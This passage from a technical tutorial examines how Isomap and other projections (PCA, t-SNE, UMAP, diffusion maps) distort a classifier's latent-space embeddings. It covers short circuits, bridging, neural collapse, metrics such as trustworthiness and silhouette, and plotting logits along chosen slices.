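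Their reply answers the objection for this data set, but it requires a usable range of $\epsilon$. Noise shrinks that range. If it moves each point by up to $c$, two points on neighbouring turns can come $2c$ closer, so the largest safe $\epsilon$ falls by $2c$. Tenenbaum and colleagues put the noise limit at about 12% of the gap between turns for 1,000 points, and 20% for 2,000.

Beyond some noise level, no neighbourhood radius $\epsilon$ gives a good graph. *Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* (2022) tested two noisy Swiss rolls with 50 points per unit of area. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35, some values of $\epsilon$ between 0.14 and 0.18 gave a good graph. At a ratio of 30, edges between turns of the roll appeared at $\epsilon = 0.12$, which was still too small for the graph to cover the surface properly. The paper also tested a grid of 2,500 points on a torus, each joined to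 eight neighbours, with two random long-range edges added per point. The shortest-path distances then had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true ones. Random edges are a harsh test, but the result suggests that Isomap's distances can quickly become useless as wrong edges are added.

### Finding bad edges by their curvature

Deleting the longest edges is an obvious repair, but a short circuit need not be long. A better clue is whether the two ends of an edge have neighbours in common. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, measure this with a quantity called Ollivier–Ricci curvature. For an edge between $x$ and $y$ it is

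$$\kappa(x,y) = 1 - W(x,y),$$

where $W$ is the smallest average number of graph steps needed to move the neighbours of $x$ onto the neighbours of $y$, leaving out $x$ and $y$ themselves. If the two points have exactly the same neighbours, nothing has to move and $\kappa = 1$. If the edge is the only link between two neighbourhoods, every move takes three steps: to $x$, across the edge, and on to a neighbour of $y$. Then $\kappa = -2$.

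Strongly negative curvature marks an edge as a suspect, but some good edges have it too. The method therefore has a second stage. It temporarily removes all the suspects and measures the shortest remaining path between the ends of each one. It deletes the edge for good only if that path is longer than

$$\frac{\pi(\pi+1)(1-\lambda)}{2\sqrt{24\lambda}}\,\epsilon.$$

In experiments with synthetic surfaces, the method treated edges with $\kappa \le -0.2$ as suspect, and $\lambda = 0.01$ put the path limit at about $13\epsilon$. On a noisy Swiss roll, it removed every short circuit and no good edges. Pruning by curvature alone also removed every short circuit, but it removed 15% of the good edges too. Pruning by length removed only 40% of the short circuits. Isomap unrolled the noisy roll only after pruning.

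*Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) proposes a different curvature that separates good edges from bad ones more reliably in the first stage. Both curvatures pruned accurately once the second stage was added, so the choice of curvature seems to matter less than checking for an alternative path.

These tests used surfaces whose short circuits were known. On a classifier's embeddings, an edge between two classes may be a short circuit or may join two examples that are similar. Saidi and colleagues warn of this ambiguity in their own results on handwritten digits, where pruning removed 15% of the edges between classes and 8% of those within classes. Pruning can make the classes look better separated than they are, so a map of the pruned graph should appear beside a map of the unpruned one.

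The same caution applies to *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), which keeps every edge but lengthens those with negative curvature, partly because a hard cut-off can miss short circuits that fall just outside it. Its distances emphasise clusters by design, so they are poor evidence that a network has formed clusters.

### Separated classes

A good classifier leaves gaps between its classes, and the neighbourhood graph often splits there. If the software then joins the pieces at their closest points, as scikit-learn does, the layout of the classes can depend on very few embeddings.

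In this example, a two-dimensional latent space contains two classes. Class A has 11 embeddings in a row, at $(0,0), (1,0), \dots, (10,0)$. Class B has a parallel row at $(0,5), \dots, (9,5)$, with its last embedding slightly out of line at $(10, 4.9)$. With $\epsilon = 1.2$ the graph has two pieces, and the repair joins $(10,0)$ to $(10,4.9)$. Every path between the classes must now use this edge, so Isomap lays the two rows end to end in a straight line 24.9 units long. The embeddings $(0,0)$ and $(0,5)$, which are 5 apart in the latent space, land at opposite ends. If the left end of class B were out of line instead, the repair would join the left ends, and the right ends would land far apart.

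With one bridge between two pieces, running from $a^*$ in the first to $b^*$ in the second, the distance between any $a$ and $b$ is

$$d_G(a,b) = d_G(a,a^*) + \lVert a^* - b^* \rVert + d_G(b^*,b).$$

For distances between classes, only each point's distance to its end of the bridge matters. Rotating class B about $b^*$ would leave every graph distance unchanged, so the map cannot show how the classes are oriented relative to each other. *Isometric Multi-Manifolds Learning* (2009) makes this criticism of single-edge repairs. It adds that with three or more pieces, the bridges can also change distances within a class, because a path may leave the class by one bridge and return by another.

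More bridges make the map less dependent on any one pair. *ClusterGraph* (2024), which builds its graph from clusters of points, can join each cluster to the few nearest clusters outside its own piece of the graph. Other methods map each piece separately, then position the pieces using a small skeleton of selected points, which preserves distances within classes. Isomap estimates distances along a surface, but there may be no surface between separate classes, and none of these methods adds data there.

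A narrow neck or a single thread of points between two clusters in the map is a reason to suspect a bridge. The direct test is to list the edges that join each pair of classes, delete the embeddings at their ends, and refit the map. If the classes move relative to each other, their positions depended on those embeddings. It is then better to map each class separately and use a table to report the distances between classes, calculated in the full latent space.

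### Loops

Some data lie on closed curves. For example, when a picture of a galaxy is rotated through a full turn, its embedding returns to its starting point. Isomap can find such a loop but cannot draw it with the right distances.

The smallest case is the square from the previous section, four points on a cycle with steps of length 1. Its eigenvalues were 2, 2, 0 and $-1$, and Isomap stretched each side from 1 to 1.41.

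Using more points doesn't help. For any even number $n$ of evenly spaced points, the top two eigenvalues are both

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{2 - 2\cos(2\pi/n)},$$

which makes every side exactly $\sqrt2$ times too long. With 100 points, opposite points are also too close, at 45 units apart instead of 50.

If the whole data set is one loop, a uniform stretch does little harm, but losing the loop's shape can matter more. Isomap uses only distances along the curve, so it draws a long, thin loop as a circle and places embeddings far apart even if they face each other across the narrow part. For the same reason, it tends to enlarge a hole in a sheet.

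Closed surfaces have a similar problem. *Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* points out that Isomap needs three axes for the surface of a sphere, although the surface has only two dimensions. A two-dimensional map of the sphere must put some distant points close together.

The eigenvalues that Isomap discards are a useful check. Large negative ones mean that no flat map, in any number of dimensions, can reproduce the graph distances. For example, a long, evenly sampled loop has two equal top eigenvalues and a pair of negative ones about a quarter as large. These eigenvalues don't show whether the loop is real, because a short circuit in the graph can also create one. If deleting one or two edges makes the loop disappear, a short circuit probably caused it.

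### Equidistant classes

Three classes at equal distances from one another fit on a page as an equilateral triangle. Four form a tetrahedron, which does not fit. In general, $C$ equidistant points need $C - 1$ dimensions. If the distance between every two class means is $s$, centring the squared distances gives

$$B = \frac{s^2}{2}\,H,$$

where $H$ is the centring matrix. This has $C - 1$ eigenvalues equal to $s^2/2$ and one equal to 0. A two-dimensional map therefore keeps a share

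$$\frac{2}{C-1}$$

of the spread between the means. That is 67% for four classes, 22% for ten and 2% for a hundred.

Because the eigenvalues are equal, the choice of axes is also arbitrary. A tetrahedron looks like a triangle with the fourth point in the middle when viewed from directly above one corner, and like a square when viewed from another direction. Both views keep two-thirds of the spread, but only in the first does one class seem to lie between the other three.

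In practice, small irregularities in the distances determine which axes Isomap uses. Suppose ten class means are equidistant except for one pair, which is 1% further apart than the rest. The direction through that pair then has the largest eigenvalue, so Isomap makes it the horizontal axis. The map shows the two means at opposite ends and the other eight in a vertical line halfway between them. Anyone who read it literally would conclude that these two classes are opposites and the other eight are intermediate, even though all ten are almost equally far apart.

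An Isomap often shows several classes crowded together in the middle and a few at the edge. We can check this layout by calculating the distances between all pairs of class means in the full latent space, which for ten classes is only 45 numbers. If these distances differ by only a few per cent, the map is no evidence that some classes are closer together than others.

### Neural collapse

Training can push a network towards exactly this arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven sets of images and kept going long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They observed four changes, which they called neural collapse:

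- The embeddings of each class in the penultimate layer shrank towards their class mean.
- The class means moved towards equal distances from their overall mean and equal angles to one another.
- The weights of the linear head lined up with the class means.
- The head increasingly chose the class whose mean was nearest to the embedding.

If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are two class means, measured from the overall mean, the second change can be written as

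$$\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For ten classes, the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, is 96.4 degrees. If each mean is a distance $r$ from the centre, any two are $r\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart, where $C$ is the number of classes. This is $1.49r$ for ten classes. A network that recognises ten kinds of animal would then put cats as far from dogs as from frogs. The collapse within each class breaks up the neighbourhood graph, so the map also has the bridging problem.

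Later work has narrowed the conditions for equidistant classes. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several: balanced classes, training beyond zero error, and no more classes than the latent dimension plus one. If a model stopped training early or has many rare classes, its classes may be far from equidistant.

Collapse on training images does not guarantee collapse on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it often occurred on the training set but not on the test set. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) notes that other researchers did find collapse on test samples. Hui and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to definitions, since theirs requires the spread within a class to vanish for a training set of any fixed size. The 2023 paper also found that finer structure can survive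 inside collapsed classes. A map of training images can make the separation look much cleaner than it is on new images, because test embeddings from the same network may spread out around the tight clumps that training embeddings form.

The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, also affects collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared optimisers in about 3,900 training runs. They concluded that full collapse does not occur under AdamW, a common optimiser that shrinks the weights separately from its main update. It did occur under plain gradient descent and Adam, which shrinks the weights as part of its main update.

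But a map shows only embeddings, and these can become nearly equidistant without full collapse. In a comparison of selected runs with four optimisers, AdamW's run departed least from equal lengths and angles, with a score 82% below its value at the start of training. Zhao and colleagues call this partial collapse because the head's weights had not lined up with the class means. The table of distances is therefore still needed for a network trained with AdamW.

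### Residual variance

Residual variance is $1 - R^2$, where $R$ is the correlation between the graph distances $d_G(i,j)$ and the distances on the map, over all pairs of points. Researchers usually calculate it for maps in one, two, three and more dimensions and look for the elbow, the point after which it stops falling much. *Contagion Dynamics for Manifold Learning* instead takes the lowest number of dimensions for which the residual variance is below 5%.

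If the curve levels off at two dimensions, a flat map can represent the graph distances well. If it is still falling at six or seven, the two-dimensional map leaves out a lot. With ten tight, equidistant classes, the curve should keep falling until the ninth dimension.

A low residual variance is weaker evidence of an accurate map than it looks, because correlation ignores a constant offset. In the four-point loop, four of the six distances are 1 in the graph but 1.41 on the map, and the other two are 2 in both. Plotting map distance against graph distance gives only two distinct points, which always lie on a straight line. The correlation is therefore 1 and the residual variance is 0, even though four distances are 41% too long.

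Residual variance also doesn't test whether the graph is correct. The hinged rows of classes A and B score 0 because the map reproduces their graph distances exactly. Replacing $d_G$ with the straight-line distances between embeddings can reveal this kind of error. However, that comparison also penalises Isomap for unrolling a curved surface, which is its purpose, so a large difference is a reason to inspect the graph but doesn't prove a fault.

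### Trustworthiness and continuity

A reader of a map usually assumes that points which look close are close in the latent space. Trustworthiness measures how far this is true. For each point $i$, let $U_k(i)$ be the set of false neighbours: points among its $k$ nearest on the map but not among its $k$ nearest in the latent space. Let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of $j$ when all other points are sorted by their latent distance from $i$. Then, for $k < N/2$,

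$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \left(r(i,j) - k\right).$$

A false neighbour lowers trustworthiness much more if it ranks 500th in the latent space than if it ranks just outside the first $k$. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the latent space swapped, so it penalises true neighbours that the map has pulled apart. Flattening a sphere lowers trustworthiness because the front and back land on top of each other, while tearing it open lowers continuity because neighbours on either side of the tear are separated.

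With 1,000 points and $k = 10$, a map that places points at random scores about 0.5, not 0. Trustworthiness is still about 0.95 when nine of each point's ten map neighbours are correct and the tenth is a random point.

Both measures are local when $k$ is small. The hinged rows score a perfect 1 on both at $k = 2$, since the map keeps the order within each row. The map gets the distance between the classes wrong, but two neighbours per point are too few to detect this. It helps to calculate the scores for both a small $k$ and a $k$ about the size of a typical class. Colouring each point by its contribution to the sum shows where on the map the false neighbours are.

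### Silhouette in the latent space and on the page

If the claim is that classes form separate clusters, the silhouette tests it more directly. For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other points in its class, and let $b_i$ be its mean distance to the points of the nearest other class. Its silhouette is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the point sits well inside its class, a value near 0 means that it lies between two classes, and a negative value means that it is closer on average to another class. The mean over all points should be calculated twice, once using distances in the full latent space and once using distances in the Isomap plot.

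A large gap between the silhouette in the latent space and the silhouette in the projection means the projection has changed how separated the classes look. Suppose two classes in 256 dimensions have means 10 apart, and every coordinate varies around its class mean with a standard deviation of 1. Two points are typically 22.6 apart if they share a class and 24.7 apart if they don't, so the silhouette is only about 0.09. If we project the points onto the two directions of greatest spread, nearly all the variation within classes disappears and the silhouette rises to about 0.8.

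A flat boundary halfway between the means would separate these classes almost perfectly, so the picture isn't false. But the clusters look tight and distant on the page because the projection leaves out 254 dimensions of scatter. With many equidistant classes, the bias can go the other way. Classes that are distinct in the latent space can overlap on the page, making the silhouette lower on the page than in the latent space.

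As with the colours of a map, the choice of labels matters: a high silhouette calculated with predicted labels is no evidence of accuracy.

### Changing the neighbourhood size and the sample

A map drawn with one value of $K$ doesn't show how much it depends on that value. In *p-ISOMAP*, Choo, Reddy and colleagues drew a Swiss roll with 8, 40 and 100 neighbours. With 8 the map was an unrolled sheet, while with 100 it showed the roll's curved shape. Once every point is a neighbour of every other, Isomap is the same as classical scaling of straight-line distances and can't unroll the surface. Choo and colleagues regard the different maps as useful views of the same data, and developed a way to update a map when $K$ changes without recomputing it from scratch. Looking at several maps is sensible, but a claim about distances along a surface should rest only on maps whose neighbour links follow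 that surface.

For a sample of a few thousand embeddings, one might try $K$ = 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50, and record for each value the number of connected pieces before any repair, the residual variance in two dimensions, and the class nearest to each class on the map. At low $K$ the graph may be in pieces, and a sudden rise in residual variance as $K$ grows suggests that short circuits have appeared. A feature of the map is believable if it persists over the range of $K$ between these two problems. If no such range exists, as on the noisier roll in *Contagion Dynamics*, changing $K$ will not fix the map.

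Resampling tests how much the map depends on particular embeddings. Each resample draws half of the embeddings from each class at random and fits a new map, and this is repeated perhaps 50 times. An edge between two embeddings remains only if both are drawn, which happens in about a quarter of the samples, so a layout that depends on one bridge or one short circuit will change often. The comparison should use distances between class centres on each map rather than their coordinates, because maps can flip and axes with nearly equal eigenvalues can rotate into one another.

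A useful summary is how often each class has the same nearest class across the maps. If ten classes were equidistant, any given class would be another's nearest about 11% of the time by chance. If two classes are nearest neighbours in 48 of 50 maps, sampling doesn't explain it, but Isomap's distortion might, because Isomap stretches a loop the same way in every sample. The pair should therefore also be close in the table of latent distances.

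## Choosing between Isomap and other projections

Every projection loses information, and each method preserves a different property of the data, which determines what conclusions about classes a map can support. The main alternatives to Isomap are PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and diffusion maps. Like Isomap, these use only the embeddings, while methods such as DeepView also use the classifier's output.

### PCA: variance

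Principal component analysis (PCA) drops the embeddings onto the flat plane that captures most of their variance. Let $U$ be a matrix with two perpendicular columns of length 1, and let $\bar z$ be the mean embedding. PCA chooses the $U$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \lVert U^\top (z_i - \bar z) \rVert^2$$

and draws point $i$ at $U^\top (z_i - \bar z)$. Classical scaling of straight-line distances gives the same map, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, point out. Isomap is therefore PCA with graph distances in place of straight-line ones, and comparing the two maps shows what the graph has changed.

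PCA projects points orthogonally onto a plane, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. If two classes are 3 units apart at their closest points on a PCA map, their sampled embeddings are at least 3 units apart in the latent space. Overlap on the map is much weaker evidence that the classes overlap in the latent space. Suppose two classes differ by 4 units along one coordinate, with no scatter along it, and both vary along two other coordinates with a standard deviation of 5. The variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 25 along each of the others, so PCA discards the only coordinate that separates the classes. They overlap on the map, although a flat boundary in the latent space separates them perfectly.

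The distance between two class means on a PCA map is never greater than the true distance. PCA keeps a continuum in order if it is fairly straight, but does not unroll a spiral.

### t-SNE: neighbour probabilities

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts distances into probabilities. The probability that point $i$ picks point $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\lVert z_i - z_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

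The method chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, and 30 is a common setting. Averaging the two directions gives $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2N$. On the page, the corresponding probability $q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)$, and t-SNE looks for the positions that minimise

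$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

A pair of points with a high $p_{ij}$ adds a large penalty to the sum if the points land far apart on the map, while a pair with $p_{ij}$ near zero adds almost nothing directly.

### UMAP: a weighted neighbour graph

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The link from $i$ to $j$ has weight

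$$v_{j|i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ again adapts to each point. The combined weight is $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$. With $w_{ij} = 1/(1 + a\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^{2b})$ for constants $a$ and $b$, the stated objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left[ v_{ij} \log \frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}} \right].$$

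The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. The software samples the pairs it pushes apart, so it doesn't minimise exactly this sum. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against overconfidence in UMAP's maps and recommends confirming any insight by experiment.

Because of $\rho_i$, every point's nearest neighbour gets weight 1, however far away it is. An embedding 50 units from everything else is therefore linked to its nearest neighbour as strongly as a point in the middle of a class is, so the map is a poor guide to how unusual the embedding is.

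### Why gaps and cluster sizes are weak evidence

Suppose all distances between embeddings within one class grow tenfold, but the class stays well away from the others. In UMAP, $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ also grow tenfold, so every weight stays the same. The widths in t-SNE adjust in the same way. Both methods would draw the class at about its old size, so a small cluster on the map doesn't mean that the class is compact.

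The objectives also contain little information about the distance between separate classes. With $\sigma_i = 1$, the numerator of $p_{j|i}$ is about $10^{-22}$ for a point 10 units away and $10^{-87}$ for a point 20 units away. Both are effectively zero, so doubling the gap makes no practical difference. In UMAP, the weight between two points is exactly zero unless one is among the other's nearest neighbours.

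The arrangement of the clusters then depends heavily on where the points start. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recommends starting from a PCA map for this reason. Starting this way can put the clusters in sensible places, but the objective does little to keep them there.

A projection can show gaps that don't exist in the data. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat square in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the square, but t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 broke it into clumps with gaps between them. The two maps had almost the same trustworthiness scores, because most neighbouring points remained neighbours. The paper's Gap Index did distinguish them. It divides the map into triangles with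 data points at the corners and compares each triangle's share of the total area with its share in the original space.

They also tested t-SNE on five real clusters of equal size and spread. It separated all five but compressed the space between two of them and stretched the space between the other three. A reader could count the clusters correctly but misjudge which ones were close.

Rerunning the method catches only some of these errors, because a false cluster may survive identical reruns. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. On one set, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, which made the clusters that disappeared suspect. But on a single round cloud with no clusters, the runs produced nearly identical dense and sparse patches that were only noise.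 Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run and taking the median position of each point reduced such patterns.

t-SNE and UMAP are better at showing which examples are neighbours. If the colours of two classes mix throughout a cluster, the classes probably mix in the latent space too, and counting the labels of each embedding's nearest neighbours there can confirm it. Both methods can also reveal distinct groups that deserve a closer look. They can keep short stretches of a continuum in order but may cut it into pieces, as t-SNE did with the square.

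### Diffusion maps: random-walk distance

A diffusion map measures how similar two points are as starting places for a random walk. The walker steps from $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2/\epsilon)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert z_i - z_l \rVert^2/\epsilon)}.$$

After $t$ steps, the probability of being at $l$ is $(P^t)_{il}$. The diffusion distance compares these probabilities for two starting points:

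$$D_t(i,j)^2 = \sum_l \frac{\left((P^t)_{il} - (P^t)_{jl}\right)^2}{\pi_l},$$

where $\pi_l$ is the share of time that a very long walk spends at $l$. The map places point $i$ at $(\lambda_1^t \psi_{1,i},\, \lambda_2^t \psi_{2,i})$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest eigenvalues of $P$ below 1 and $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are the matching eigenvectors, suitably scaled. Using all the eigenvectors would reproduce $D_t$ exactly.

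A random walk uses all paths between points, while Isomap uses only the shortest. On a densely sampled sheet, one false edge accounts for a small share of the walker's steps but can shorten thousands of Isomap's distances. The random walk's advantage is much smaller on a thin thread of points, because if each point has two true neighbours, a walker at either end of a false edge takes it a third of the time.

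Diffusion maps preserve the order of points along a continuum but not their spacing. For evenly spaced points along a line, the first coordinate follows a cosine, so the first tenth of the line takes up 2.4% of the horizontal axis, while the middle tenth takes up 15.6%. The second coordinate is a function of the first and bends the line into an arch, which a reader could mistake for a second source of variation.

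The method also makes separate classes look more compact than they are. Suppose a walker in either of two classes has a probability of 0.001 per step of crossing to the other. The eigenvalue for the split between them is 0.998, which falls to 0.82 after 100 steps. An eigenvalue of 0.9 for a pattern within a class falls to 0.00003 over the same steps, so each class shrinks almost to a dot. The distance between the dots reflects how rarely the walker crosses, which is a poor measure of the gap's width when the classes are far apart. With many separate classes, two coordinates can show only a few of the splits.

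### The case for Isomap, and against it

Isomap's main advantage is that its objective includes the graph distance between every pair of points. For a sample of 1,000 embeddings, that is 499,500 distances. UMAP with 15 neighbours gives at most 15,000 of those pairs, or 3%, a weight above zero. Isomap can therefore show that the two ends of a continuum are far apart, and roughly how far along it each example lies. De Bodt and colleagues list continuous structures as the typical use of Isomap, and clusters as the typical use of t-SNE and UMAP.

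This advantage depends on a graph free of short circuits, a problem PCA avoids because it doesn't use a graph. Isomap also scales poorly. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on data sets of at least two million points, for which Isomap's full table of distances would take at least 32 terabytes. Every method here crowds equidistant classes in two dimensions.

The choice depends largely on how well the classifier separates its classes. If the classes join up, as they often do in earlier layers, Isomap works well for showing gradual change from one to another. If they form separate pieces, a PCA map is safer to put beside the table of latent distances because it does not depend on bridging edges.

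### One classifier in four projections

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, compared four projections of the same embeddings against a measure calculated in the full space. They ran 80 images from each of 16 broad classes through ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet photos, and used its logits as the latent space. The classes formed tight clusters on the t-SNE and UMAP maps but overlapped on the Isomap and PCA maps.

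An embedding's $k^*$ is the rank of the first embedding from a different class when all the others are sorted by their distance from it. Dividing $k^*$ by the number of images in the embedding's own class makes classes of different sizes comparable. The distribution of $k^*$ within a class shows whether most of its members have long runs of neighbours from their own class.

None of the maps made clear how much the classes differed in clustering. The mean $k^*$ was 0.57 for airplanes and 0.62 for elephants, so the first neighbour from another class was typically around the 46th or 50th nearest. For bicycles and dogs, the means were 0.15 and 0.14, or about the 12th and 11th nearest. Kotyan and colleagues call airplanes and elephants clustered and bicycles and dogs fractured, with cars and trucks in between. t-SNE and UMAP made the embeddings look highly clustered overall, while Isomap and PCA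 made them look mixed.

A low $k^*$ doesn't prove that a class has split into separate clusters. If five images from other classes were scattered evenly through one intact cluster of 80, the mean would be about 0.18 and the class would probably count as fractured. Real splits are plausible for dogs because ImageNet has many separate classes for breeds, and the network learned to tell them apart. $k^*$ doesn't measure accuracy either, since the network classified 97.5% of the bicycles correctly.

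These results date from December 2023, and ResNet-50 was an old design even then. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same study found 9 clustered in ResNet-50 and 243 in a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The class-by-class figures are therefore a poor guide to current classifiers. The disagreement between the projections will date less quickly because it follows from their objectives, and experiments by Ros and colleagues in 2026 show that t-SNE still produces misleading gaps.

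### How people misread projections

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics published since 2008. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, UMAP in 31 and Isomap in at most four. For each paper, they checked whether the chosen method preserves what the task requires. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. Many papers used them for those comparisons anyway, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for choosing their method. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also at least partly unsuitable.

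The review counts unsuitable choices of method, which may not have led to wrong conclusions. It judges each method by name because almost none of the papers reported their settings. Interviews with 12 practitioners support the view that knowledge of these methods is limited. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings, and four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

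*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in the sciences it surveyed. Researchers in those fields often used projections to explore data and also to confirm hypotheses, which can lead to spurious interpretations.

Using PCA doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret a projection correctly, either. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Literacy*, gave 47 university students an online test with four options per question, and kept 44 of the responses. The students answered 97.3% of the questions about plain scatterplots correctly. When they had to draw conclusions from projections of a wine data set, they scored 57.7% with PCA and 56.8% with t-SNE. One t-SNE question marked two wines on the map and asked what their positions implied about the distance between them, with "cannot be determined"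 among the options. The published scores cover blocks of ten questions, so they don't show how many students got this one wrong.

Students who knew more about a method read its maps better, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. The sample was small, and the knowledge questions always came first, so they may have prompted better answers later. Even so, a caption stating what the method preserves seems an easy precaution. Neither study tested how people read Isomap projections, so there is no reason to assume they read those any better.

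### Matching the question to the method

The table applies when the embeddings are a fair sample and, for Isomap, when the graph has passed the tests for short circuits and bridges.

| Question | PCA | Isomap | t-SNE and UMAP | Diffusion map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two classes separate? | Yes, if the map shows a gap | Suggestive; check latent distances | Weak evidence; gaps may be false | Suggestive; exaggerates compactness |
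| Do two classes overlap? | Weak evidence; flattening can cause overlap | Weak evidence, for the same reason | Suggestive if colours mix; check latent neighbours | Weak evidence; other coordinates may separate them |
| What is the order along a continuum? | Reliable only if it is fairly straight | Best choice | Short stretches only | Good for order, poor for spacing |
| Which classes are closest? | Lower limits on distance only | Useful if the classes join up | No | No, if the classes are far apart |
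| Which class is most spread out? | Only in the two directions shown | Rough guide along the surface | No | No |
| Which examples are neighbours? | Often wrong in many dimensions | Moderate | Best choice; check latent neighbours | Moderate |

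## Drawing a slice along chosen directions

Drawing a slice requires a starting point, one or two directions and the classifier's head, but no sample of embeddings. The directions largely determine which questions readers can use the slice to answer.

### Logits along a line

The simplest slice is a line. Start at a point $z_0$, move in a direction $u$ of length 1, and plot every logit against the distance $t$:

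$$g_k(z_0 + t\,u).$$

The class with the highest curve is the predicted class, and a decision boundary lies wherever the top two curves cross.

Suppose a linear head has three classes, with logits $(2, 1, 0)$ at $z_0$. Moving $t$ units along $u$ changes them to $(2 - t, 1 + t, 0)$, so class 2 overtakes class 1 at $t = 0.5$. Moving $t$ units along a perpendicular direction $v$ changes them to $(2 - t, 1, 2t)$, so class 3 overtakes class 1 at $t \approx 0.67$. Class 2 never has the highest logit along $v$, so a plot of that line alone would not show that class 2 is closer to $z_0$ than class 3.

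Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017) point out in *Sliceplorer* that the number of line plots grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number of planes for every pair of coordinates grows with the square of the number of dimensions. A 256-dimensional latent space therefore needs only 256 line plots. They also overlay lines from many starting points in one plot, which would show whether the logits around one example are typical. However, the overlay can become unreadable. With 500 lines through a five-dimensional test function, it was hard to tell bowl-shaped curves from a mixture of rising and falling ones until the software grouped similar lines.

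Researchers have also drawn line slices in input space. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved an image along an attack direction and found that the wrong classes filled continuous stretches of the line instead of small pockets. Class scores can curve along a line in input space because the encoder is nonlinear. Along a line in latent space, a linear head always gives straight-line plots. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) links how sharply class scores curve near the starting point in input space to how steeply they change over a wider interval.

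### From a line to a plane

A plane shows how two directions combine, which separate line plots cannot. Let $p$ and $q$ be two displacements from $z_0$, such as those from a clean image's embedding to the embeddings of two altered versions. They will rarely be perpendicular or have length 1. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns them into directions that are both:

$$u = \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}, \qquad q' = q - (q \cdot u)\,u, \qquad v = \frac{q'}{\lVert q' \rVert}.$$

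The middle step removes the part of $q$ that points along $u$. For example, if $p = (3, 4, 0)$ and $q = (7, 1, 12)$, then $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $q$ has a component of 5 along $u$. Subtracting that component leaves $q' = (4, -3, 12)$, which has length 13. The clean image is at $(0, 0)$ on the page, the first altered image at $(5, 0)$ and the second at $(5, 13)$. If $p$ and $q$ are almost parallel, $q'$ is very short and small errors can determine its direction. If they are exactly parallel, they do not define a plane.

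The next step is to evaluate the head at $z_0 + a\,u + b\,v$ over a grid of values of $a$ and $b$, and to colour each point by its predicted class. On a 201 by 201 grid (40,401 points), a linear head with 256 inputs and three classes needs about 31 million multiplications, which takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Regions narrower than the grid spacing may disappear, so small features are worth redrawing on a finer grid.

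A narrow range of $a$ and $b$ may show only one class, while a wide range may shrink the area around the example to a dot. *Model X-ray* (2024), which uses slices to detect networks with hidden backdoors, sets its range parameter to 5, rather than the 1 used in earlier work, to show more of the decision boundary.

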